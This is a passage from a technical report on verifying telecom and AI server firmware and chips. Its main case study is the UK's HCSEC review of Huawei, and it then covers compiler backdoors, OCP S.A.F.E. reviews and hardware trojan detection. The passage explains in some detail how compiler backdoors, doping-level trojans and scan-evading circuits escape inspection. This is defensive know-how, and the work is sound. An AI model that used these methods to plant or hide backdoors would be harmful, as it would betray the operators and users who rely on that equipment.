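| First system, platform A | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| First system, platform B | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Second system | 1,877 | 2,253 | 6 |
| Third system | 64,029 | 72,784 | 1 |

Only seven files out of about 75,000 needed an explanation, few enough for an auditor to examine each one closely. The engineers also tried their tools on 2,218 open-source packages from CentOS, a version of Linux. There they had to explain 5,021 of 94,888 files, too many for an auditor to examine as closely, and 52 were still unexplained at publication. These figures come from Huawei's own staff, but they agree with the Board's, and HCSEC did its own builds and compared them with the released versions.

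Even if the whole product matched, some components from other companies could still go unexamined. Huawei often had no source code for them, so its engineers couldn't rebuild them and recorded only their names and versions.

Eight builds was also a small number compared with the 42 product evaluations HCSEC completed in 2019 alone, so most of those evaluations probably concerned binaries that nobody had matched to source code. Four UK operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station that year, and each version would have needed its own match. The Board called binary equivalence "a bespoke project", meaning that Huawei produced these builds specially for the UK and not as part of its normal releases. The NCSC had no confidence that this would last.

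The HCSEC Oversight Board was more positive in its 2021 report. Huawei had met expectations by providing eight matching builds during 2020, although the Board did not specify whether these were new products or the same eight. Huawei had also committed to binary equivalence for the official release of every carrier product (equipment for telecoms operators) sold into the UK from December 2020. Its engineers reported that 239 products inside the company were using their method.

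The public cannot easily tell whether Huawei kept this commitment, because the government stopped publishing the Board's reports. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, citing a Telegraph story.

Even complete success would have shown only that the binaries matched the reviewed source code. The Board warned in 2019 that this link "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". A vendor can consistently compile the same bad code into the same binary. In the year that HCSEC verified its first eight builds, it also found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Binary equivalence makes the source code review useful because whatever the reviewers find then applies to the binary as well.

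### Trusting the compiler

Huawei gave its auditors a virtual machine that already contained the compiler and other build tools. This made a match much easier to achieve, but both sides were then using tools from the vendor under investigation.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the difficulty in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a binary, made with an earlier compiler. Thompson argued that a corrupted compiler could add a backdoor whenever it compiled a particular program. It could also recognise its own source code and pass the corruption on to each new version of itself that it compiled. Reviewers could then read the source code of both the program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating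 system that had already raised this worry.

A reproducible build does not protect against a corrupted compiler if the vendor and the evaluator both use it, because they get the same corrupted binary and their hashes match.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out the standard reply. Suppose that *A* is the binary of the suspect compiler, *s* is the source code that supposedly produced it, and *T* is a second compiler from an unrelated source. The evaluator compiles *s* with *T*, and then uses the resulting compiler to compile *s* again:

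*B₁* = *T*(*s*)

*B₂* = *B₁*(*s*)

The evaluator then checks whether *B₂* = *A*.

The intermediate compiler *B₁* should behave identically to *A*, since both are supposed to do what *s* specifies, but its machine code will differ because *T* translates source code in its own way. If *A* has no hidden additions and can reproduce itself from *s*, *B₂* should equal *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains a hidden addition, *B₂* will lack it and the comparison will fail, unless *T* happens to contain the same addition. So *T* does not have to be trustworthy in general, and an evaluator can repeat the test with several different compilers to make a shared corruption less likely. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had published.

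The method needs the compiler's source code and a deterministic compiler. GCC's source code is public, but for a commercial compiler like Wind River's, the evaluator would need help from yet another company. A successful test shows only that the compiler matches its source code, which could contain an undetected backdoor.

In practice, Thompson's attack probably shouldn't be an evaluator's first worry, because a vendor that wanted a backdoor could plant a plausible programming mistake in the source code, which is simpler and easier to deny. But an evaluator can remove much of the risk of Thompson's attack with little effort by getting open-source build tools from somewhere other than the vendor. The evaluator should take the same care with the programs that compare the finished files. SRLabs (2025), a security firm, spent 11 weeks reviewing the security of the Reproducible Builds project's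 own source code.

### What outsiders can rebuild in an AI server

Suppliers ship most of the firmware in an AI server as signed binaries without source code, so an outsider can check who released a file but cannot rebuild it. The main exceptions are the open-source projects OpenBMC and Caliptra, and parts of a few other programs.

| Firmware | What is public | What is usually closed |
|---|---|---|
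| Baseboard management controller | OpenBMC's source code and build instructions | Vendors' additions, and the older commercial products that many servers still use |
| Root of trust | Caliptra's circuit design and firmware | The chip around it |
| BIOS | EDK II, an open-source framework that many vendors start from | Much of the code that starts the processor and memory |
| NVIDIA accelerators | Source code for the Linux driver modules, which run on the host processor | The firmware that runs on the accelerator |
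| Network cards, PCIe switches, drives and power supplies | Mostly release notes | Nearly everything |

OpenBMC is a version of Linux for BMCs. The Linux Foundation has hosted it since 2018, with early support from Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Its developers build it with tools from the Yocto Project, which has worked for years to make its output reproducible. NVIDIA publishes its own version of OpenBMC and uses the software in management controllers for its recent AI servers.

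Even when the source code is public, a vendor can add closed components before it compiles and signs the file that customers install. To match the BMC firmware in NVIDIA's B300 server to its source code, an evaluator would need the exact code, tools and settings used to build the installed version, not just the latest public copy of the project. There seems to be no public example of an outside evaluator doing this for a current AI server's BMC.

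Caliptra goes further by opening part of the hardware as well. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 as a shared design for a root of trust, and anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. The project also publishes hashes of its finished read-only code, so others can rebuild the code and check that it matches. This check is especially well suited to read-only code because nobody can correct that code once the chip is made. But a matching hash does not prove that the factory put the same code into the chip, or that the company using the design left the circuit unchanged.

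The accelerator is much less open. NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its Linux driver modules in 2022. When the driver starts, it loads a signed firmware file onto a small control processor inside the GPU, and NVIDIA distributes that file without source code. An evaluator can read the code the host uses to communicate with the accelerator, but little of the firmware code the accelerator runs in response. This is a large gap because the accelerators do nearly all of the cluster's computation.

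For closed files, an evaluator would have to get source code and build tools from each supplier, as HCSEC did from Huawei. Suppliers that refuse to let outsiders repeat their builds might accept a different method. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues) proposes compiling software inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can produce a signed record of what it ran. The record links particular source files to a particular binary. The evaluator does not have to repeat the build, so a non-deterministic compiler matters less.

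The evaluator would still have to review the source code, and would also have to trust the company that made the processor. That could be a reasonable trade when a drive manufacturer compiles its firmware on an AMD or Intel server, because the two companies have separate interests. The signed record would be close to worthless if the company under suspicion had also made the processor that signed it.

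The number of releases may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Each update to any of the B300 server's 20 firmware entries produces a new binary that the evaluator must match to its source code. HCSEC took about eight years to get from its first attempt to eight verified builds, and towards the end it needed the full attention of Huawei's engineers. A cluster evaluator working at that pace would never catch up with the updates. But if suppliers made every normal release reproducible, as the NCSC had wanted Huawei to do, the evaluator could automate most of the work and check a new version before the operator installed it.

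## Reviewing the code: what evaluators found and could not find

HCSEC spent years reading Huawei's source code before it could match any of it to a binary. It also tested working equipment and examined binaries directly, so some of its findings did not depend on that match. The findings are the fullest public record of what a laboratory with good access can learn about one vendor's software.

### Several hundred flaws

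In 2018 HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the UK's telecoms operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board gave no exact figure, but thought the total was broadly in line with previous years, given that HCSEC had evaluated only 27 products in 2017. Many of the flaws were serious, and most were of familiar kinds. Some devices had default passwords or weak encryption, and others stopped working when they received malformed messages. In some, a message from the public side of the network could overwrite part of the device's memory, a common way for an attacker to take control.

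An attacker who knew about these flaws and could reach the equipment might have read users' traffic, changed the equipment's settings or shut down part of a network. Most operators had designed their networks so that outsiders could not easily reach Huawei's equipment, which made the flaws harder to exploit. The NCSC said in 2020 that, to its knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaws in the UK.

To prevent flaws like these, Huawei had required its programmers to follow a secure coding standard since 2013 and had made extensive use of commercial tools that scan code for mistakes. The NCSC still saw little improvement in the code that reached Banbury, and some serious flaws that HCSEC had reported earlier remained in newer versions.

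### Two versions of a 4G base station

In June 2018 the Board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, where engineers could search the company's live development systems on request. Huawei first presented its process for managing outside software. The NCSC then asked which versions of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library that encrypts network traffic, Huawei's products could include. The database allowed an unmanageable number, including some with known vulnerabilities and some that were no longer supported. The NCSC learned more from this search than from the presentation, partly because Huawei did not know in advance which component the NCSC would choose.

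The Board also asked HCSEC to compare two major versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. Huawei had planned to have its improvements in place by about the time it finished the later version, so that version should have been clearly better. The table shows how much OpenSSL code HCSEC found in each.

| OpenSSL code in the base station | Earlier version | Later version |
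|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 OpenSSL versions | 6, from 2 |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 | 17, from 3 |
| Fragments | From 10 | From the same 10 |

When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers must find and update every copy, so having fewer copies helps. Huawei's later version had far fewer copies, but it still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some of which dated back to 2006. An attacker could have looked up these old flaws and checked whether the base station still had them, without needing to discover a new one.

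HCSEC then looked at how the software handled memory. Programs constantly copy data within memory, and an unsafe copying function doesn't check that the data will fit, so data that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Safe versions of these functions check the size first, and Huawei's own rules required them. HCSEC counted both kinds in the binary from one of the base station's processing boards, which handles messages from untrusted sources.

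| Type of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | 9% |

These counts include only direct calls, so the real totals may be higher. An unsafe call isn't always a vulnerability, because the programmer may have checked the size elsewhere. But with about 1,200 such calls on a board exposed to the public, it would be surprising if all were harmless.

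The source code also made the problem hard to see. In C, the language of these functions, a programmer can define one name as a substitute for another. Some of Huawei's code defined the name of a safe function to mean the unsafe one, so anyone reading the program would see the safe name while the compiler used the unsafe function. Other definitions gave a safe function the size of the incoming data as the size of the destination, so its size check could never fail. The Board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". HCSEC also found that developers had inappropriately suppressed warnings from the scanning tools. Misleading names did not affect the count of calls in the binary, so evaluators have good reason to examine binaries even when they have all the source code.

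The Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair this one product. The document Huawei sent in October 2018 mostly described its existing processes and what they were meant to achieve, with little about the faults in the software it had shipped. The NCSC gave the company another four weeks and saw no substantive progress.

### A repair that introduced another flaw

In 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-access products, which connect homes and offices to broadband. The code that handled messages from users was especially badly written, and the products' old operating system lacked modern defences. The telecoms operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called extraordinary action to reduce the risk.

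Huawei released a patch on time, but the patch also added a command that turned off the product's extra layers of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC told Huawei to rewrite the message-handling code completely and redesign the product's security. Huawei updated much of the code but did not complete the rewrite. According to the Board, by the end of 2020 Huawei had rewritten some of the relevant code and fixed all the vulnerabilities, and HCSEC had examined the new code for further problems.

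An evaluator who stopped reviewing when Huawei delivered its patch would have missed the new flaw. Patches need their own review, and Huawei's took a lot of work to review because they often changed a large part of the product.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its first report that HCSEC had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". It repeated this conclusion in 2016 and in its third report to the UK National Security Adviser in July 2017. In July 2018, the Board changed its verdict to "limited assurance".

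The number of flaws doesn't explain the change, because HCSEC had been finding them for years. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, HCSEC found about as many issues per product in 2015 as in 2014, but they were subtler and more damaging, and three required intervention in live networks. The Board still gave its full assurance.

By 2018 the Board had learned that HCSEC could not trace the binaries in British networks back to the source code it had reviewed. The NCSC had also discovered that Huawei relied on another company's security-critical software, for which support would end in 2020, before many of the products containing it reached the end of their lives. Both were failures in how Huawei made its software, and the NCSC explained that the arrangement was based on the assumption that Huawei followed good industry practice and HCSEC checked the results. If a vendor doesn't follow such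 practice, evaluators can keep finding flaws and the vendor can keep fixing them without either having much reason to expect the next version to be better.

The change was also less sudden than it looked. The Board noted in 2018 that its 2017 report had already described problems with the source code deliveries and the builds, and that these problems limited any assurance it could give. The conclusion of the 2017 report did not include this warning.

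Even limited assurance depended on HCSEC's earlier work. The NCSC said in 2019 that it could offer this assurance only because the defects in the equipment already in the UK were "fairly well understood". If necessary, it could tell Huawei exactly what to repair, and it did so once that year. It had no such knowledge of new products, and thought it "highly likely" that products HCSEC had not examined would have new problems. It also could not assume that findings about one product applied to another, because Huawei's development teams worked in different ways.

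The summary of the 2021 report does not contain the phrase "limited assurance". Huawei had fixed every vulnerability that HCSEC reported during 2020, but the Board saw "no overall improvement" towards the software quality that the NCSC expected. A vendor can fix every reported flaw and still write new ones at the same rate.

### Huawei's response

In its response to the 2019 report, Huawei did not dispute the findings and said it understood the concerns and took them very seriously. In November 2018, its board had approved a company-wide programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, had written to all employees about it. Huawei also pointed out that the level of assurance was essentially the same as the year before, and called for common security standards across the telecoms industry.

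The NCSC welcomed the money but described it as a budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. A year later, it still had not seen a credible plan. Huawei's 5G products were only slightly better than its 4G ones, and HCSEC had found significant vulnerabilities in a product that had gone through the programme.

Huawei also said that its products were more stable and reliable than the industry average. That may well be true, but equipment can run for years without a fault and still be easy to attack. Guo Ping made a better argument for Huawei when he pointed out that no other vendor had faced such a review. HCSEC's findings are good evidence that Huawei's code fell short of industry standards and of Huawei's own, but they don't show how many flaws the same analysts would have found in Ericsson's or Nokia's code.

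### Did anyone plant the flaws?

In 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects HCSEC found. It blamed poor engineering and poor security habits. Li and Soo, reporting on the 2019 findings for the South China Morning Post, wrote that the watchdog had "ruled out" Chinese state interference as the cause. That is stronger than the NCSC's statement, which expressed a belief and covered only the defects HCSEC had found.

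The pattern of defects supports the NCSC's view. The same bad engineering practices appeared across several product lines, and many of the resulting flaws would have been useful to any attacker, including China's rivals. A spy agency would presumably prefer a few weaknesses that only it could use. It would have no reason to leave hundreds of copies of OpenSSL in a base station, since they mainly made Huawei's own work harder.

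This argument applies to the defects as a group, though, and is weak evidence about any particular one. If HCSEC found 300 flaws and somebody had planted one of them, poor engineering would still explain the other 299. The code might not reveal which flaw was planted, because an unsafe copying function behaves the same way whether the programmer was careless or following orders.

Two of HCSEC's findings show how hard it is to judge intent. Somebody at Huawei wrote definitions that made unsafe functions look safe, and somebody added a command that switched off a product's defences. A reader who saw either without context might well suspect sabotage. The Board thought the first might be developers hiding bad work, and attributed the second to Huawei's poor process for repairing flaws. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on what the Board knew about the company, because the code alone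 is also consistent with sabotage. The Board also said that its published report contained its full analysis, with no confidential annex, so there is no sign of further evidence behind the NCSC's statement.

A government also has less reason to plant flaws in code that is already poor. An intelligence agency that obtains the source code can look for existing flaws instead of risking being caught adding one. Intent still matters when deciding whether to trust the vendor's next release, but a code review is a weak way to establish it.

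### How many flaws remained

The number of flaws HCSEC found depended on how hard and how well it looked. In 2019 it reported significantly more flaws than in 2018, although it completed only three more product evaluations (42, up from 39). The NCSC attributed the increase to HCSEC's growing skill and to some especially poor components it had examined, not to a decline in Huawei's products. If HCSEC found so many more flaws with better tools, its reviews the year before had probably missed many.

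Software engineers sometimes estimate the remainder by borrowing a method that biologists use to count animals. Two reviewers examine the same code independently. If one finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

If the reviewers find 100 and 80 flaws with 40 in common, the estimated total is 200. Between them they have found 140, so about 60 remain. A small overlap suggests that many flaws are still hidden.

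The Board published no figures that would allow this calculation for Huawei. The formula also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. A carefully planted flaw breaks the second assumption, because whoever planted it tried to make it harder to find than the rest. Two reviewers could produce nearly identical lists of flaws and both miss it. A code review can support the claim that a product has serious flaws, or that a competent team looked for certain kinds and found none, but not the claim that no flaws remain.

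### How the industry reviews server firmware

There seems to be no equivalent of HCSEC for AI servers. The closest public programme is the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), run by the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre equipment. Microsoft and Google helped set it up because cloud companies were each paying for their own reviews of the same firmware and usually kept the results private (Bryankel, 2023, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, Microsoft Azure blog). S.A.F.E. lets a vendor have its firmware reviewed once and show the result to every customer.

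The OCP Security Workgroup's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) describes how a vendor has its code reviewed. The vendor chooses an OCP-approved company as its reviewer, and the two agree on what the review will cover. The reviewer studies the design and reads the source code, largely by hand. The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes before issuing the final reports. That check could have caught the command that Huawei added to its broadband equipment.

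Reviews come in three scopes, each building on the one before:

- Scope 1 looks for flaws in the design and code, such as built-in passwords, mistakes in memory handling, ways around secure boot and outdated libraries with known vulnerabilities. HCSEC found several of these in Huawei's products.
- Scope 2 examines the boundaries between parts of a device that should not fully trust each other.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply so that it skips a security check.

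In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) gave examples from their work at NCC Group, an approved reviewer. In one device, the boundary between the main system and a newly developed protected area was unclear, and an attacker could have used either to attack the other. In another, they quickly showed that a physical attack on secure boot was plausible.

To keep reviewers independent, the OCP Security Workgroup bars them from auditing their own parent companies and from having ties to businesses that trade in security flaws. New reviewers serve a year's probation, and OCP can withdraw its approval from a reviewer that, for example, endorses firmware with built-in passwords. But the vendor picks the reviewer and helps decide the scope, whereas the NCSC had the final say over HCSEC's programme. Reviewers also have a commercial interest in keeping vendors happy. IOActive's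 *Open Compute Project Security Appraisal Framework Evaluation* offers to help vendors meet the programme's standards before they become compulsory for selling to large data centres.

The public gets a short, digitally signed report that gives the scope of the review, identifies the exact firmware by its hash, and lists each vulnerability with a brief summary and severity score. The detailed report normally stays confidential. It includes the number of days the reviewers spent, how they tested the product, which areas they could not cover, and what they thought of the design. An outside evaluator would need this information to judge how much confidence to place in a clean result, because a two-day review and a two-month review can both list no vulnerabilities.

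The vendor also controls whether a report is published. Kondziela and colleagues assure vendors that reviewers publish nothing without an explicit request, although a reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the vendor provided too little information. If a flaw will take a long time to fix, the vendor may leave it out of the report or delay the whole report, typically for up to 90 days. Products with bad reviews may therefore never appear on the public list, so a missing report could mean that a review went badly or that no review took place.

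A product's place on that list is limited evidence of its security. The Open Compute Project's *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* promises vendors an "approved product" designation and a logo, but Kondziela and colleagues stress that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review, and a published report can include flaws that the vendor hasn't fixed. OCP has since added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for devices. A review against them can confirm that a product meets the requirements, rather than only record that "a review occurred", in the words of Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

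S.A.F.E. reviews have covered some of the parts in an AI server. AMD was one of the first companies to try publishing a short report, for its MI300X accelerators, and SK hynix published one for a solid-state drive. NCC Group reviewed the firmware of Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, using testing methods it had helped OCP design for the programme.

The programme requires a new assessment for every production version of the firmware. After the first review, the reviewer can focus on what the vendor changed, which makes frequent releases more manageable. An evaluator can use the hash in the short report to identify exactly which file the findings apply to. But the published steps do not require the reviewer to rebuild that file from the source code, so without a reproducible build the evaluator still has to trust the vendor that the file matches the source.

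### Flaws in servers already in use

Researchers outside these programmes keep finding serious flaws in server firmware. In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed a vulnerability in BMC software from AMI, which many server makers use. It let an attacker who could reach the BMC over the network bypass the login and take control of the server. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on machines from several manufacturers, including a Hewlett Packard Enterprise model built for AI training. The company also found about 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs exposed on the internet. The number on private networks, where a BMC ought to be, is unknown but probably much larger. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, the first BMC flaw on that list.

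Eclypsium discovered the problem while studying AMI's fix for a similar login flaw that Eclypsium had reported in 2023. Researchers also found new problems after a fix at Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers. In January 2025, Supermicro released a fix for a flaw, found by NVIDIA's security researchers, that let its BMCs accept unauthorised firmware. That September, Binarly, a company that analyses firmware binaries, reported that an attacker could get around the fix and that a related flaw defeated the BMC's root of trust on some models. Both attacks required administrator access to the BMC, which limits who could use them, but a dishonest cluster operator would already have that access.

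In these cases, one supplier's mistake affected products that other companies had tested, or remained after a first attempt to fix it. The same thing happened with Huawei's broadband equipment, so faulty repairs are not unique to one vendor.

### What AI changes

HCSEC never had more than about 40 staff, so it could not have covered Huawei's products without automated tools. AI models have since made this kind of code review much cheaper.

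Some of the best evidence on cost comes from a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, concluded in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software and challenged teams to build AI systems that would find and fix them without human help. Together the finalists' systems found 86% of the planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate the share that the systems missed, which HCSEC could never do. But they designed the flaws as a fair test, whereas a hostile vendor would try to keep anyone from finding its flaw.

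In January 2026, OpenSSL's developers released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all discovered by AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding flaws. Human reviewers had missed some of them for more than 20 years, even though OpenSSL is among the most closely examined software in the world. Less popular code has probably had far less attention.

In March 2025 Microsoft reported 20 vulnerabilities in three open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a device's operating system. One of them, U-Boot, also starts many baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that run OpenBMC. Microsoft's researchers used an AI tool to narrow the search and estimated that it saved them about a week. Current models are much more capable than the one they used.

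These results mostly come from software with public source code. An evaluator with access to a vendor's source code could get the same benefit, and could check how much the findings of different models overlap. Models that share training data may miss the same flaws, so a large overlap would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent human reviewers. For closed accelerator firmware, an evaluator without the source code would have to work from the binary, which is slower and gives a model less information.

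Attackers can use the same tools, and they need only one exploitable flaw. If a vendor takes months to repair what reviewers find, easier searches could make a cluster less safe for a while. Vendors would also receive many more reports than Huawei did and have to write and test many more patches. Some of those patches will themselves need fixing, as happened at Huawei, AMI and Supermicro.

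## Inspecting chips for malicious changes

Unlike faulty firmware, the circuit of a finished chip can't be repaired with an update. Every firmware review also depends on the chip carrying out its instructions faithfully. A hardware trojan could leak encryption keys, shut the chip down or let one program read another's memory, even if the firmware matched its source code exactly.

### Who could alter a chip

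Engineers describe a chip in a language much like a programming language. Design software turns the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. The software then produces a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every feature. A foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) manufactures the chip from that file.

A design supplier could hide a trojan in a ready-made block that it sells, and a tool maker could write design software that inserts one. Later, an intruder could alter the layout file on its way to the foundry, or the foundry could change it before production. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one foundry employee with access to the files could make a small substitution alone, and the production line would process the altered file as usual.

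An evaluator who uses the layout file as a golden reference can look for changes made after the design was final, but not for a trojan that a design supplier or tool maker inserted earlier. Most research on imaging chips assumes that the finished design is trustworthy, so it addresses tampering by the foundry but not by the vendor.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Destroys the chip? | What it tends to miss |
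|---|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Correct answers, and ideally the vendor's own test patterns | No | Trojans that stay inactive during the tests |
| Electrical and electromagnetic measurement | Usually trusted chips, or recordings made from them | No | Small or inactive circuits |
| Analysis of design files | The netlist or source design, and a specification for formal proofs | No | Anything added after the file was final |
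| Electron-microscope imaging | The layout file or a trusted chip | Yes | Changes that leave the visible layout alone |
| Infrared imaging | A chip with its back exposed, and a layout or reference image | No | Changes to individual gates on modern chips |

### Running the chip and checking its answers

The simplest check is to run the chip and see whether it gives the right answers. This doesn't damage the chip, but it can't cover every possible input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 10²² years. Testers therefore have to choose what to test, and whoever designs a trojan will try to keep it inactive under the conditions testers are likely to choose.

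Factories test almost every chip through a scan chain, extra wiring that lets a tester load values into the chip's internal registers and read back the results. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a 2024 post on open-source hardware designer Andrew Huang's blog, bunniestudios, explains that scan chains are good at finding accidental manufacturing defects but can miss malicious circuits. The chip can detect when a scan is running, so a malicious circuit could give correct results during the scan and misbehave afterwards. Outsiders can rarely run these scans anyway, because vendors keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain permanently before shipping.

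Buyers of off-the-shelf processors usually have neither the design files nor a trusted chip. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to work around this by studying a similar processor whose design is public. They simulated ordinary programs on that design and noted which internal events were rare, since a trojan's designer would probably choose a rare event to trigger it. A language model then wrote short test programs to cause those events and revised the ones that failed. The researchers ran the programs on two other processors, whose design files they had not used to write the tests.

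The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events (83%) on one of these processors and 86 of 101 (85%) on the other. The model was a small one from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

Running more programs can also help. If *n* test programs independently have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, ..., *pₙ* of activating a particular trojan, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)...(1 − *pₙ*)

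Three programs that each have an independent 50% chance of detecting a trojan would together have an 87.5% chance. But if the trojan responds only to something that none of the programs does, each program's chance is zero, and adding similar programs doesn't help.

The percentages in *COVERT* also measure activation, which is easier than detection. Hasan and colleagues worked with simulated open-source processors, so they could look inside and see whether an event had occurred. Someone testing a real chip sees only its output, and a trojan that copied a key could activate during the test without producing a wrong answer.

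### Measuring power, heat and radio emissions

A working circuit draws power, warms up and gives off electromagnetic radiation. An extra circuit changes all of these slightly, so an evaluator can look for chips whose measurements differ from those of a trusted chip.

Getting the trusted chip is the hard part. In 2007 Agrawal and colleagues, a team that included IBM researchers, proposed measuring a batch of chips, then taking a few apart to confirm that they matched the design. The measurements from those few become the reference for the rest. This leaves most of the batch intact, but its reliability depends on how well the few are inspected. If the foundry had put the same trojan in every chip, all the measurements would match, and only taking chips apart could expose it.

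Genuine chips also differ from one another because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) lists this variation among the main weaknesses of such measurements, along with noise, changes in temperature and voltage, and the difficulty of locating the source of an odd signal. For example, Huang writes in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) that a few kilobytes of hidden memory, enough to store malicious code, would change the power consumption of the small processor he studied by no more than ordinary manufacturing differences do.

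The A2 paper (2016), by researchers at the University of Michigan, gave evidence that a useful trojan can be too small to show up in measurements. The researchers manufactured a processor with a malicious addition about the size of a single logic gate. Ordinary test programs did not activate it, and its power use was too small to stand out. A complete set of images of the chip could still reveal such an addition, because even one extra gate takes up space.

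### Searching the design files

An evaluator who has the netlist can look for a trojan without inspecting a physical chip. Checking the netlist is the main way to catch a dishonest design supplier. One approach is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design always obeys a stated rule, such as never sending a key to an output. Unlike functional testing, the proof covers every possible input. But it covers only the rules that somebody thought to write down, and Popryho and colleagues note that proofs become very resource-intensive for large industrial designs.

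The alternative is to train a program on circuits with known trojans to pick out suspicious gates in new ones. Researchers have reported excellent results for many such detectors. Most researchers train and test them on Trust-Hub, a public collection of small circuits with trojans added, and two recent studies suggest that the results depend heavily on that collection.

*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) tests the same detectors while changing only how gates are split between training and testing. Trust-Hub contains several versions of the same circuit with different trojans in it, so a random split trains a detector on one copy of a circuit and tests it on a nearly identical copy. In the four circuit families with more than one version, all but two of 46,628 non-trojan gates had a gate with the same name in another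 version.

The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged gates that really belonged to a trojan) and recall (the share of trojan gates that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the results for two common kinds of detector, averaged over five groups of circuits.

| How the researchers chose the test gates | Random forest | XGBoost |
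|---|---|---|
| At random from all 16 circuits | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| All gates from one circuit | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| All gates from every version of one circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

The last row is closest to an evaluator's situation, because the chip under inspection will be new to the detector. In that test, the random forest found 39% of the trojan gates, down from 85% with the random split. It also wrongly flagged 0.31% of normal gates, which would mean 310,000 false alarms in a design with 100 million gates. The drop in detection appeared in all five groups of circuits that Xiao and colleagues used, but its exact size may not apply elsewhere, because five groups is a small sample and none included industrial designs.

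Trust-Hub's biggest circuits have tens of thousands of gates, while large commercial chips have tens or hundreds of millions. To test what happens when the design is also much larger, Popryho and colleagues took three detectors trained on Trust-Hub and ran them on seven designs, the largest with about 1.8 million nodes. They had added harmless patterns that resemble trojans to these designs.

One detector could not process the four largest designs. On the smallest, it detected an anomaly but located it incorrectly, and from the second design onwards it was no better than chance at finding the rarest signals. A second detector became less sensitive as the designs grew. The third, NetVGE, highlighted parts of the affected regions even in the largest designs, but its accuracy was only 49% to 70% and it could not identify the exact gates. Popryho and colleagues developed NetVGE, so they had no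 obvious reason to understate its performance.

Harmless patterns are only a stand-in for real trojans, and a detector trained on large designs might do better. Still, a clean result from one of these detectors isn't evidence that a commercial chip is free of trojans.

### Comparing the chip with its layout

Imaging can detect inactive trojans, because a circuit takes up space whether or not it is running. But in 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that, contrary to a long-held assumption, a trojan can leave a chip's visible layout unchanged. They altered a circuit's behaviour by changing only its doping, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, so the circuit looked the same as the original under ordinary optical inspection.

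Another team showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal doping differences under suitable conditions. According to Dorschel and colleagues, doing this uniformly across an entire chip would be expensive and difficult. Most inspection researchers therefore study only how well microscopes can find changes to the layout.

The best public test is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which examined four real chips. The researchers split into a red team and a blue team. The red team could not alter chips that had already been made, so it made ten changes to each chip's layout file, at random positions. The blue team, which did not know the positions, then had to find where each chip differed from its file.

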